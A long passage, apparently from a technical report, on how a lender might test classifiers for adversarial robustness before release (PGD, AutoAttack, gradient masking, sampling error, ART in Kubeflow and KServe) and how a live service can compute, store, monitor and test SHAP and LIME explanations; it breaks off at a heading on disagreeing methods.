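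An attack's steps must together be large enough to use the whole budget. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, sets a budget of 0.1 and ten steps of 0.02, so a pixel can reach the limit in five steps. Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*, used PGD to harden a classifier of handwritten digits, with 20 steps of 0.01 and budgets of up to 0.30. Those steps can move a pixel by at most 0.20 in total, so the attack could not use the whole of the larger budgets unless it started from a random point.

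### How a weak attack produces a false pass

A high score on a robustness test may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. Bouras and colleagues report that FGSM with a budget of 0.25 cut their original model's accuracy to 33.43%. After adversarial training, the model's accuracy under FGSM was 83.27%. They tested the hardened model only with FGSM, although they had used the stronger PGD in training. A release check with an 80% threshold would pass this model, but its accuracy under PGD could be well below 80%.

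Gradient masking can make the error much larger. A model's gradients are masked when they are zero or misleading at most inputs, even though small changes can still fool the model. Suppose an engineer adds a step that rounds pixel values before they reach the payslip network. Rounding is a step function, which is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient through it is zero. FGSM then leaves every photograph unchanged, and the measured robust accuracy equals the ordinary accuracy. The same can happen by accident when a network is so confident that the computer rounds its tiny loss to zero.

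Defensive distillation is a well-known example. It trains a network on the smoothed probabilities of an earlier network, which can make the new network's gradients too small for standard attacks to use. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) presented three attacks, for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms, that fooled a distilled network on images it had classified correctly.

A tester should suspect masking if a one-step attack succeeds more often than PGD, or if an attack without gradients succeeds more often than one that uses them. A security evaluation curve, which plots accuracy against the budget, provides another check. With a budget large enough to turn any payslip into a uniform grey rectangle, the network can only guess. If its measured accuracy stays well above chance, the attack is failing. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) describes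 an "optimality" score, computed from such curves, that measures how effective the attack was. A pipeline could store this score alongside robust accuracy.

Testers also run several attacks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. AutoAttack, a suite that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, combines four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

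An input counts as robust only if every attack in the suite fails on it. Suppose the payslip network classifies 860 of 1,000 photographs correctly. PGD fools it on 250 of them, and Square Attack fools it on 200, including 60 on which PGD failed. Robust accuracy would be 61% against PGD alone, 66% against Square Attack alone, and 55% against both together.

AutoAttack has few settings to get wrong, which suits an automated check. However, one of its loss functions compares the scores of four classes, so the lender would have to replace that function for a network with only two classes. A fixed suite can also miss weaknesses in an unusual defence. In workshop slides, Chen, an IBM researcher, distinguished between three kinds of tester: the model's developer, who can run adaptive white-box attacks designed for that model; an outside inspector, who runs fixed attacks; and an end user, who has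 only black-box access. The lender is the developer, so if it adds a rounding step as a defence, it should also write an attack that gets around the rounding.

### What a run costs

PGD on 1,000 inputs, with 50 steps and 5 restarts, needs up to 1,000 × 50 × 5 = 250,000 forward passes, which compute predictions, and as many backward passes, which compute gradients. The number is usually lower, because the test can skip inputs that the model already gets wrong and stop working on each of the others once an attack succeeds. In the worst case, the test would take a little over eight minutes on a graphics processor that handles 500 photographs a second, or about three and a half hours if the network is so large that the processor handles only 20 a second.

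Gradient-free attacks need no backward passes but many more queries. By default, AutoAttack allows Square Attack 5,000 queries per input, or up to five million for 1,000 inputs. To reduce the total, it runs Square Attack last, only on inputs that the other attacks failed to make the model misclassify. If 610 inputs remain, the maximum is about three million queries.

Formal verification would prove that no change within the budget can fool the model, instead of searching for one that does. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* notes that this problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, and that the verification tools mainly suit smaller models. A release check for a large network therefore has to rely on attacks.

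### Measurement noise

A test on a sample has a margin of error. If p is the measured robust accuracy and n the number of inputs, the 95% interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.62 and n = 1,000, the margin is 0.03, so the interval runs from 59% to 65%. A measured 62% therefore does not establish that the true value is above a 60% threshold. Narrowing the margin to two percentage points would take about 2,300 inputs.

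A model whose true robust accuracy is 58% has about a one-in-ten chance of scoring at least 60% on a random sample of 1,000. If the team drew a new sample after every failure, the model would pass within five attempts about 40% of the time. The team should therefore choose the sample and the random seeds that determine the attack's starting points before it sees any results. Fixing the seeds makes the test repeatable, apart from small differences in processor arithmetic, but does not make the score more accurate.

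A stricter rule would require the lower end of the interval to be above the threshold. With 1,000 inputs and a threshold of 60%, a model would need to score about 63% to pass. This rule blocks more good models, so the lender might have a person review results between 60% and 63%, or repeat the test on a larger sample chosen in advance.

It is easier to detect a decline by comparing the new model with the old one on the same inputs. Suppose the results for 1,000 payslips are as follows:

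| | New model correct under attack | New model wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Old model correct under attack | 580 | 60 |
| Old model wrong under attack | 30 | 330 |

The old model scores 64% and the new one 61%. If the lender had used a separate sample for each model, the margin of error on this 3-point difference would be about 4.2 points, and the decline could easily be due to chance. Because both models were tested on the same payslips, the lender can ignore the 910 on which they agree and compare them on the other 90, which split 60 to 30 in the old model's favor. If the models were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about two of every thousand samples. The 95% interval for the decline is roughly 1 to 5 points.

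The lender must start from the same original photographs for both models but run the attack separately on each model. With a training budget of 0.30 and an attack budget of 0.25, Bouras and colleagues' hardened model correctly classified 89.81% of the adversarial examples made for the original model, but only 82.22% of those made for the hardened model. Reusing the old examples would have overstated its robust accuracy by almost eight points.

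A fixed sample becomes less useful over time because developers make choices that happen to suit it and drift makes it less like current data. The lender could draw a new sample every quarter and run both the current model and the candidate on it, so the comparison stays fair.

### Trees, loan fields and converted models

FGSM and PGD cannot attack the lender's trees, which have no useful gradient. Some black-box attacks estimate a gradient by changing a feature slightly and measuring how the score changes. These also tend to fail on trees, because a small change usually crosses no split and leaves the score the same, which results in another false pass. Decision-based attacks avoid this problem because they need only the final decision. They start from an application that the model approves and move it towards the declined one while keeping it approved.

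RBC Borealis, the research arm of a Canadian bank, added black-box wrappers to its attack library, AdverTorch, so that the library could test any type of model. The wrappers were part of its work on a model validation platform.

The lender's threat model is narrow enough to test every distinct case, because the score changes only when a feature crosses a split in one of the trees. If the trees split on income, directly or through the debt ratio, at 25 points within the permitted 10,000 dollars, and on time in the job at 12 points within the permitted year, each applicant has 26 × 13 = 338 combinations to test. For 1,000 defaulted loans, this takes 338,000 predictions, a manageable number for trees. Testing them all gives the exact robust accuracy for those loans, whereas an ordinary attack gives only an upper limit.

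The number of combinations grows quickly as more fields become editable. ART also includes a verification method for tree ensembles, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. If that bound is above the threshold, the lender doesn't need to search further.

An attack can also produce a loan application that could not exist, such as one with half a dependant. A library can allow this during the search and convert the result to the nearest valid application afterwards. The conversion may undo the attack, so the test should query the model again with the converted application before it counts a success. If the test counts impossible applications as successes, it will make the model look weaker than it is and may block a good release.

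The model the lender tests may also differ from the one it deploys. Engineers often convert a network to another file format or compress it, for example by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32. Compression can change predictions near the decision boundary, and the rounding can mask gradients. The lender could create adversarial examples on the uncompressed network and try them on the compressed one. It should then run Square Attack on the exact file it plans to deploy.

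The model registry can prevent a mix-up between the two files. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (2026), a review of practitioners' advice, includes the recommendation to separate training from deployment, for instance with a registry. For each tested file, the lender's registry could store a hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does. The deployment pipeline would then accept only a file whose hash has a passing result. If the registry also keeps the result for every input, the lender can compare the next candidate with this model without repeating the old attack.

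### Setting the threshold

Robust accuracy depends on the data, the attack and its budget, so a threshold copied from a research benchmark is of little use. The lender could begin by measuring the model already in service, then report test results for a few releases without blocking any. After that, it could block a candidate that is clearly less robust than the current model on the same inputs. It would also need an absolute minimum, because robustness could decline slightly with each release and still pass the comparison every time.

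Making a model more robust often lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. In the experiments by Bouras and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.37% with a training budget of 0.10 to 98.55% with a budget of 0.30. This drop is small, but handwritten digits are easy to classify, and the drop can be much larger on harder images.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and what they cost. Suppose one candidate classifies 86% of ordinary inputs and 67% of attacked inputs correctly, while another manages 84% and 76%. If q is the share of inputs that attackers have altered, the second model makes fewer errors only when:

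9q > 2(1 − q)

This requires q to be above about 18%, which is more than most lenders are likely to face. But a forged payslip that passes may cost far more than a genuine one that staff have to check by hand. If q is 2%, the robust model is cheaper when an error on an attacked input costs at least 11 times as much as an ordinary error. This calculation probably still favours the robust model too much, because it assumes that every real attacker is as effective as the test.

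The lender's fraud team can roughly estimate both q and the cost of an error. A threshold based on these estimates is still easier to defend than a round number, and the team can revise it when it learns more about attacks. If someone overrides a failed test, the registry should record who did so and why.

### Which tests to run, and when

AI Singapore's *How do I assess model robustness?* suggests running robustness tests in the CI/CD pipeline, the automated steps that build and release software, at the same level as ordinary model evaluation. This works for tests that finish in minutes, but a full suite on a large sample would delay every change. The lender could divide the work like this:

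| When | What to run | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Every code change | Short PGD attack on 50 inputs, using a reference network known to be easy to fool | Stop the change and check the test code |
| Every newly trained model | PGD with restarts and a gradient-free attack for the network, or the exact search for the trees, on the fixed sample | Block the release |
| Every conversion or compression | Saved adversarial examples and Square Attack on the file to be deployed | Block that file |
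| Every month, and after a new attack or library version appears | Full suite on a larger, fresh sample | Review the model in service |

Running the attack on the reference network checks that the attack still works. If the network's robust accuracy suddenly rises, a change has probably broken the attack or the wrapper. The monthly run tests a model that has already been released, so a poor result can lead the lender to replace the model or return to an earlier version.

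A company that releases a model twice a year may not need all this automation. According to *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment*, practitioners recommend full automation but don't think it is always necessary, particularly for teams that won't try many different models. An engineer could start the longer tests by hand, as long as the deployment pipeline still blocks any model without a test result.

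### ART in KServe and Kubeflow

In March 2021, Singh and Sun announced on the Kubeflow blog that KFServing, now called KServe, had integrated ART. Kubeflow is an open-source platform for running machine-learning pipelines on Kubernetes, which manages programs across a cluster of computers. KServe serves finished models on Kubernetes.

KServe's *Using ART to get adversarial examples for MNIST classifications* shows how to attach ART to a classifier of handwritten digits as its "explainer", using a configuration file. The user sends one image and its correct label to the explain endpoint, and ART runs Square Attack against the model. ART returns either an altered image that the model misclassifies or a message that it could not find one. According to the page, a slow attack may exceed the response time limit.

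This component therefore computed one adversarial example at a time and did not calculate robust accuracy. A team could send it 1,000 images and count the successful attacks, but would have to treat timeouts as missing results, because if timeouts counted as failed attacks, a model could score better by responding slowly.

ART's component for Kubeflow Pipelines was closer to a release check. NIST's *CVE-2026-31230 Detail* describes its script as an FGSM robustness evaluation for PyTorch models that takes the input shape and value range as arguments. The evaluation function also accepts the loss function and optimizer as text, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026). The component loads the model's weights from a file, which can come from object storage, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-31229*. All three records report security flaws that let an attacker run code through the component's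 inputs.

The evaluation takes little compute because FGSM needs only about 1,000 forward and backward passes to create attacks for 1,000 inputs. However, a model that isn't robust is more likely to pass a test that uses FGSM than one that uses PGD with restarts, so a team that used this component to block releases would have needed to add a stronger attack.

*CLAIMED, a visual and scalable component library for Trusted AI* (Kienzler and Nesic, 2021) describes a Kubeflow pipeline, built for IBM and the University Hospital of Basel, that trained a network to detect COVID-19 in CT scans. The library included components for evaluating robustness, using ART, as well as fairness and explanations. A "blessing" component used the evaluation results to decide whether the model was ready, and another component published it through KFServing. The paper reports no robust accuracy and no threshold for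 the blessing, so it shows how to connect the steps but not how well the check worked.

The same tools could also test a model on the data it receives after release. Arrikto's *Kubernetes AI Day North America 2021 Recap* describes a demonstration in which two IBM engineers used logged requests and ART to test a model in production. The lender could use logged requests as the fresh samples for its monthly run, once the true labels are available.

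### Evidence of use in 2025 and 2026

Published cases of a company withholding a model because of its robust accuracy are hard to find. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes studies that include adversarial tests in the release process, but a published design does not show that a company uses it. Ahmed (2026), in *CTML*, tried a continuous-testing framework on a predictive-maintenance system and found problems including drift, falling performance and pipeline bottlenecks, which are operational faults rather than attacks.

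Some organisations do package the tools for regular use. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31230* confirms that OpenShift AI, the company's commercial platform, includes ART, though it doesn't show how many customers use ART. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* documents adversarial tests that run through Kubeflow Pipelines, but these tests are for language models.

The US Department of Defense is the clearest example of an institution with a use for ART. HEART is a selection of ART's tools that works with JATIC, the department's collection of software for testing AI. It adds metadata for checking the quality of an assessment and an interface for people who write little code. PyPI's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* lists test and evaluation engineers as its intended users. Their assessments could inform a decision to deploy a model, even if that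 decision is not automated.

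## How can a live service explain its predictions?

A live service can explain a prediction within a few milliseconds if its model consists of decision trees and the explainer uses their structure. Explainers that work on any model have to query the model thousands of times, which can take ten seconds or more. The choice of explainer therefore largely determines whether a lender can show an applicant its reasons immediately or only the next morning.

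### Dividing a score among the features

SHAP treats the features as players who share a payoff, which is the model's score. Let F be the set of all features and v(S) the score when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. Equivalently, the method adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

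Suppose a simplified version of the lender's model uses only income and debt. The predicted probability of default is 0.20 with neither known, 0.35 with income alone, 0.30 with debt alone and 0.60 with both. Income adds 0.15 if it is included first and 0.30 if second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.225. Debt adds 0.10 or 0.25, so its value is 0.175. The two values sum to 0.40, the full increase from 0.20 to 0.60. The increases from each feature alone total only 0.25, and the method splits the remaining 0.15 equally between the two features.

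Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of adding up feature contributions has three desirable properties. The contributions sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. However, this result doesn't define what makes a feature "unknown". Most models need a value for every feature, so the SHAP library replaces an unknown feature with values from a background dataset and averages the scores. This can pair one applicant's debt with another's income in a highly implausible combination.

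### Kernel SHAP and LIME

Kernel SHAP obtains Shapley values from a regression and works on any model. It marks each feature as known (1) or unknown (0), computes the average score for each combination, and fits a linear function whose coefficients are the contributions. As Lundberg and Lee proved, the coefficients equal the Shapley values if a combination with s of M features known has this weight:

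π = (M − 1) / [(M choose s) × s × (M − s)]

The weight is infinite when no features or all features are known, so the function must match those two scores exactly. In the loan case, the contributions must therefore sum to 0.40. The other two scores alone would give 0.15 for income and 0.10 for debt, which is 0.15 too little in total. Those two scores have the same weight, so the regression divides the shortfall equally and again gives 0.225 for income and 0.175 for debt.

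LIME also fits a linear model to altered versions of the input. It gives more weight to versions close to the original and penalises complicated explanations. Lundberg and Lee point out that its designers chose these settings by rule of thumb, and that the results are not Shapley values. If the weighting ignored the case in which both features are unknown, a linear function through the other three scores would give income 0.30 and debt 0.25. Each number is how much the score would fall if only that feature became unknown. These numbers are useful, but they sum to 0.55, so the lender could not present them as shares of the 0.40 difference.

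### What an explanation costs

With 11 features, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of known and unknown features. Testing them all against a background dataset of 100 rows takes 2,048 × 100 = 204,800 model evaluations per explanation, or about 10 seconds at 20,000 evaluations a second. With 30 features there are more than a billion combinations, so Kernel SHAP tests only a sample. By default, the SHAP library sets the sample size to twice the number of features plus 2,048 combinations.

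The simplest way to shorten the running time is to use a smaller background dataset. Ten rows would cut it to about one second. The library's recommended options are a single reference row or a summary made with k-means, which groups similar rows and keeps the centre of each group. In an example in InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations*, 455 background rows trigger a warning about slow running times. However, a smaller background also changes what the explanation compares the applicant with.

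Published timings vary with the settings. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (2026), a study of data-centre monitoring, measured an average of 31 milliseconds for Kernel SHAP and 283 for LIME on a graphics processor. Kernel SHAP used only 100 samples, so this does not show that it is faster. LIME's slowest runs took more than 650 milliseconds, and a website has to allow for such delays as well as the average. *ShaTS* (2025) tested explanations for industrial sensors that report every second. Kernel SHAP often missed the one-second limit, and larger settings frequently needed more than the processor's 16 GB of memory.

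TreeSHAP avoids most of this work by following the branches of the trees. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), TreeSHAP's running time is proportional to the number of rows, trees and leaves and to the square of the maximum depth. TreeSHAP has two common variants. Background TreeSHAP averages over a background dataset, as Kernel SHAP does. Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the number of training rows that went down each branch, which the model already stores.

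Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, timed TreeSHAP on three models that detect attacks in network traffic from 39 features:

| Model | Prediction, one row | TreeSHAP, one row | TreeSHAP per row, batch of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.05 ms | 1.3 ms | 1.1 ms |
| XGBoost | 0.27 ms | 3.3 ms | 0.29 ms |
| Random forest | 14 ms | 126 ms | 140 ms |

A random forest averages many trees, which are usually deeper than XGBoost's. Both models detected attacks well, but the forest took 476 times as long to explain the batch. A team that chooses a model by accuracy alone could miss this difference until it tries to add explanations. The lender already uses XGBoost, so TreeSHAP should be fast enough for its website, although the lender's model may be larger than Tolay's.

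For XGBoost classifiers, TreeSHAP by default explains the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of the probability p, so correct contributions can look wrong when compared with probabilities. Tolay's first check made this comparison and was invalid. In log-odds, the rise in probability from 12% to 24% is 0.84. The lender must therefore convert the contributions before it tells anyone that missed payments added nine percentage points.

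### Explain endpoints

The designs for delivering explanations differ mainly in when they do the work:

| Design | When the explanation is ready | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Explain endpoint | After a separate call, or with the prediction | Another component to run and monitor |
| Explanation on request | When someone asks, or for selected decisions | No stored explanations for the rest |
| Overnight batch | The next day | Too late for the website |
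| Learned approximation | With the prediction | Its errors are hard to notice |
| Readable model | With the prediction | May be less accurate |

KServe's *Data Plane* describes a service with a predictor that runs the model, an optional transformer that prepares the inputs, and an optional explainer that queries the predictor. A client sends a loan application to an address ending in ":predict" to get a score, or to one ending in ":explain" to get an explanation. KServe records response times separately for predictions and explanations, so the lender can see whether explanations are slowing down even if predictions are not.

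TrustyAI's *KServe explainer* describes an open-source component that fits this design. The component accepts the same data at both addresses and returns a contribution for each feature. It uses LIME unless the team selects SHAP in the configuration, and LIME's contributions don't necessarily add up to the score.

A score and its explanation can also come from different versions of a model if the lender requests them in separate calls. This can happen during a canary release, when KServe can split traffic between two versions. The lender's software should request the explanation from the version that produced the score.

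Amazon Web Services (AWS) combined the two calls in SageMaker Clarify, which it closed to new customers in July 2026. AWS's *Online explainability with SageMaker Clarify* describes how the explainer runs on the same machine as the model, calls it for predictions and returns the attributions with the result. AWS's *Invoke the endpoint* warns that an endpoint with an explainer uses a response format incompatible with the old one. Adding explanations could therefore break a website that expects only a score.

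Clarify uses Kernel SHAP, so the amount of computation it needs also depends on the number of background rows and the number of feature combinations. According to AWS's *Synthetic dataset*, multiplying the two gives the number of model evaluations. With one background row and default settings, 10 features need 1,022 evaluations and 20 features need 2,088. If the total is too large, the request can time out.

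### Wikimedia's trial

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, considered an explain endpoint for a model that predicts whether other editors will revert an edit. The engineers' notes, mostly from 2023, are in *Investigate Explainer for Revert-Risk model* on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker.

The first candidate was Alibi's Anchor algorithm, which looks for a simple rule that is usually enough to produce the same prediction. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, larger query batches give more confidence in the rule but take more computing time. The engineers were also concerned that the explainer might need access to training data. TreeSHAP did not need that access, and they had already found that it worked with their classifiers.

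They then ran KServe's own example on a test machine, using AI Explainability 360 to explain a text classifier. The explanation took 14.3 seconds. The example did not use the revert-risk model, so this time only suggests how slow a general explainer may be. For comparison, a related model for Wikidata has a target of 500 milliseconds for most predictions, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

TreeSHAP needs direct access to the trees, so the explainer would have had to load a second copy of the model and repeat all the predictor's work. One engineer concluded that a method that only queries the predictor would suit KServe better. Such a method would save memory but bring back the thousands of queries. The lender could instead run TreeSHAP inside the predictor and return the contributions with the score. This needs only one copy of the model, but it ties the prediction code to the explainer.

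The engineers also noticed that V2, the newer version of KServe's interface, had no explain endpoint. KServe's current documentation still lists none, so a team that moves to V2 has to provide its own endpoint for explanations. The Wikimedia task was still open, with no record of a deployed explainer. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, an earlier LIME experiment had promising results, but the team closed the follow-up task when it retired the system the experiment was for.

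According to one comment in the notes, raw SHAP values might not suit the people who would read the output, and the service could group the contributions by what they describe, such as the text, the media or the user. The lender could likewise combine several credit-file features into a single reason.

### Explaining fewer decisions, or explaining them later

The lender does not have to explain every decision. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a day and declines 2,000. At about 10 seconds each, Kernel SHAP would take about 28 hours of computing to explain every decision, but less than six hours to explain only the declines. SageMaker Clarify supported this selection with a filter that, according to AWS, determines which records to explain.

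Explaining only selected predictions saves less computing when the system cannot tell which decisions matter. Tolay tested rules meant to reserve explanations for the cases most worth an analyst's time, including attacks that the detector had missed. On test data with equal numbers of attacks and harmless connections, the rules saved 28–32% of the computing while still explaining about 90% of the missed attacks. When they explained about 95% of the missed attacks, the saving fell to 15–23%. The lender can choose which decisions to explain more easily because it knows at once whom it has declined.

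Explaining predictions in overnight batches removes the time limit. It also suits XGBoost, whose predictions Tolay could explain about 11 times faster per row in a large batch than one row at a time. The lender would have to store the exact inputs and model version behind each decision, because an applicant's file may change before the job runs. A nightly job works for letters and internal reviews, and its results can also be used to monitor attributions.

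### Learned approximations and readable models

A neural network can learn to compute each feature's contribution along with its prediction. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, trained such a network, ShapPFN, on 256,000 artificial datasets. ShapPFN adds up the contributions to get its prediction. Training penalizes the network when the contributions don't match its average output with some features masked.

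On 14 datasets, Kernel SHAP took an average of 610 seconds to explain 50 rows, while ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds. A few slow datasets raise Kernel SHAP's average, but its median of just under two minutes is still far slower. The two methods' contributions agreed closely, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be perfect agreement). Without the penalty, R² fell to 0.18, even though the contributions still summed exactly to the prediction.

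The lender would have to replace its model to use this method. On a public dataset of loan applicants, ShapPFN reached an AUC of 0.822, against 0.851 for a random forest. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. The comparison with Kernel SHAP covered only datasets with few features and left out the loan data, so the quality of ShapPFN's explanations on that data is unknown.

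A service can explain a readable model's predictions without approximation. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP contribution of a feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. A single decision tree shows the conditions that led to each result. Tolay's tree was almost as accurate as XGBoost, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.9854 against 0.9856. It took up about half a megabyte, though, so a person could probably follow one decision but not read the whole tree.

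On Sena and Azevedo's loan data, however, a single tree reached an AUC of only 0.738, far below the random forest's. The accuracy lost by choosing a simple model depends on the data and the type of simple model. The IBM team's two-rule model, for example, lost only a little accuracy in FICO's contest. Before it builds an explainer, the lender can test on its own past loans how much accuracy a simple model would lose.

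### What to store with the model

An explanation depends on more than the model and the application, so the registry has to store everything needed to reproduce it, starting with the background data. These data set the baseline, and AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* calls the choice of baseline crucial. Suppose a linear model adds one percentage point for every 1,000 dollars of debt and an applicant owes 20,000. Debt contributes 8 points if the baseline is the average applicant, who owes 12,000, but 12 points if it is the average approved customer, who owes 8,000.

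The background rows may be past customers' records, so the registry that stores them needs the same access controls as the loan database. A k-means summary reduces this exposure, but its rows may combine values that no real applicant could have. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no separate background file, because the training-row counts it uses are stored in the model.

The explainer's settings include the method and variant, the number of samples, the output scale and the random seed. AWS's *ClarifyShapConfig* recommends setting a seed to get the same result every time. Without one, a sampled explanation could change slightly between the letter to an applicant and a later review of any complaint the applicant makes.

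The library version matters because defaults change. Since version 0.47 of the SHAP library, Kernel SHAP has selected only ten features per explanation by default. If the lender's model has 20 features, an upgrade could reduce at least ten contributions to zero. The rest would still sum to the full difference, so checking the total would not reveal the change. Version 0.45 also changed the type of object the library returns for models with several outputs, which could break code that reads the results.

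In *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications*, Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues require a system to track the explainer used with each model and the explanations it generates. It should also track the data behind those explanations. They collected their requirements from companies in fields such as mining, paper production and electronics. Their design registers explainers alongside models and serves them in the same way.

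In the architecture, domain experts review explanations before release to check that the model has learned relevant patterns, and end users see them with the live output. In a pulp mill, for example, a vibration analyst might notice that the model relies too heavily on one sensor, while an operator who disagrees with a recommended action might want a counterfactual. Users' feedback then goes into further training.

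In 2023 the full architecture was still mostly a plan, and the component for user feedback was a prototype that could not yet accept comments on explanations. One system for electronics served several image classifiers but had no automatic retraining, alerts or data monitoring. The paper gives no response times for explanations and no evidence that they improved decisions, so it is mainly useful to the lender as a checklist.

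### Watching for attribution drift

Attribution drift is a change in how much each feature contributes to a live model's predictions. The model stays the same between releases, so a lasting change usually means that the applicants or the data about them have changed. The lender can measure this drift within a day, without waiting for loans to default. Attribution drift also shows whether a shift in the data affects the predictions, which the data scientists interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues wanted to know.

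AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* compares rankings with a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Let a(f) be the average size of feature f's contribution in the training data. The calculation is:

DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1), and NDCG = DCG / iDCG

Here f′ᵢ is the feature in place i of the live ranking, and iDCG is the same sum with the features in their training order. An unchanged ranking scores 1. In AWS's example, a college-admissions model has training contributions of 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. The order reverses in the live data, so DCG is 0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.716. Dividing by the iDCG of 1.041 gives a score of 0.69, and Clarify raises an alert because the score is below 0.90.

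This threshold can miss changes that a lender would care about. Suppose missed payments contribute 0.09 on average, debt 0.06 and time in the job 0.03. If debt overtakes missed payments as the most important feature, NDCG falls only to 0.92, which doesn't trigger an alert. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the live contributions, so debt could have twice its usual effect without changing the score, as long as the order stayed the same. The lender should therefore also chart each feature's average contribution and set limits based on its normal weekly variation.

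This kind of monitoring is still possible after Clarify's closure. AWS's *Clarify availability change* suggests scheduled jobs that run the SHAP library and log the results in MLflow. These jobs should use the same background data and settings every time, because a change in the explainer could otherwise look like a change in the applicants.

### A pipeline that logs explanations but does not test them

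Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, built a pipeline for models that predict heart disease. The pipeline blocks a model's release if either of two fairness measures exceeds 0.05. The first is the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions. The second is the larger of the differences in their true-positive and false-positive rates.

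The pipeline computes SHAP and LIME results and stores them with the model, but no result can stop a release. The paper presents both fairness and explanations as operational gates, yet it gives thresholds only for fairness and data drift. The stored results are still useful because a reviewer can later see which features mattered in each version.

The SHAP timings are harder to interpret because two tables in the paper give very different figures. In one table, the original XGBoost model took 125 milliseconds on a sample of 300 rows, including the time to create the stored files. That is about 0.4 milliseconds per row, close to Tolay's result. On a larger dataset, XGBoost took 101 milliseconds and a random forest took 3,397. The other table lists 125 seconds for the pipeline's SHAP step, which may be a different job or an error in the unit. The paper does not reconcile the two figures, so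 a team should measure its own explainer before relying on either.

The abstract refers to results in production, but the 30 days of drift monitoring were simulated. The paper also describes a 0.07 difference between men and women as compliant during monitoring, although the limit for release was 0.05. The study shows that ordinary tools can block a release and store explanations automatically, but it provides little evidence of how such a pipeline would perform in a hospital.

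Ten clinicians rated the usefulness of the explanations for three patient cases on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave SHAP's global plots 4.5, counterfactuals 4.2 and LIME 3.1. One criticism of LIME was that it was too technical for routine use. The group was small, and the study did not test whether any explanation led to better decisions.

### Testing explanations automatically

The lender could use explanations as a release check if it could define a bad explanation. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* suggests monitoring explanations for completeness, stability, fidelity to the model and relevance. The lender can quantify some of these qualities.

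The simplest test, for completeness, checks that the contributions sum correctly. Tolay ran it on 50 predictions, and XGBoost's largest error was about four millionths of a log-odds unit. The test catches a wrong output scale or a mismatched model file. It cannot show that the contributions are right, because the version of ShapPFN that agreed poorly with Kernel SHAP also produced contributions that summed correctly. As a second test, the lender could run the explainer on a linear model, for which the correct contributions can be calculated by hand.

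A stability test makes a small change to an input and compares the explanations. Tolay started with 100 network connections and changed nine continuous features by an amount scaled to 1% of each feature's usual spread. Changes counted only if the predicted class stayed the same and the model's confidence moved by no more than 0.05. Tolay then compared the five most important features before and after, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one.

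The random forest averaged 0.89 on this measure, the single tree 0.87 and XGBoost 0.78. XGBoost, the fastest ensemble to explain, was thus also the least stable. Its median was 0.67, which means that another feature typically replaced one of the top five. If the lender's model behaves similarly, two nearly identical applicants could receive different lists of reasons. The lender could reduce the problem by reporting only reasons that are clearly more important than the next one on the list.

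A stability test does not show whether explanations are correct. An explainer that gave every applicant the same reasons would pass. An explanation can also change and still be accurate, because a tree model may use different features on either side of a split.

Faithfulness tests check whether the features an explanation ranks highest affect the model's predictions. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* ranks the sensor readings behind a prediction, replaces the top one with its average, then the top two, and so on up to eight. If the ranking is faithful, the prediction should change more than it would if random readings were replaced. The lender could do the same with missed payments and debt. However, the replacement values may create applications unlike any in the training data. The test also favours explainers that treat unknown features the same way the test does.

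A faithful explanation shows which features a model uses, but not whether a retrained model would perform worse without them. In Tolay's XGBoost model, one feature dominated the library's built-in importance ranking. When Tolay removed it and retrained the model, the F1 score fell by only 0.00002, because other features carried much the same information. Naming that feature would still correctly explain the original model, but a lender that removed a suspect feature might find that the new model made the same decisions using other features.

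These tests also assume that nobody has tried to deceive them, although researchers have built models whose explanations hide what drives the predictions.

### When methods disagree

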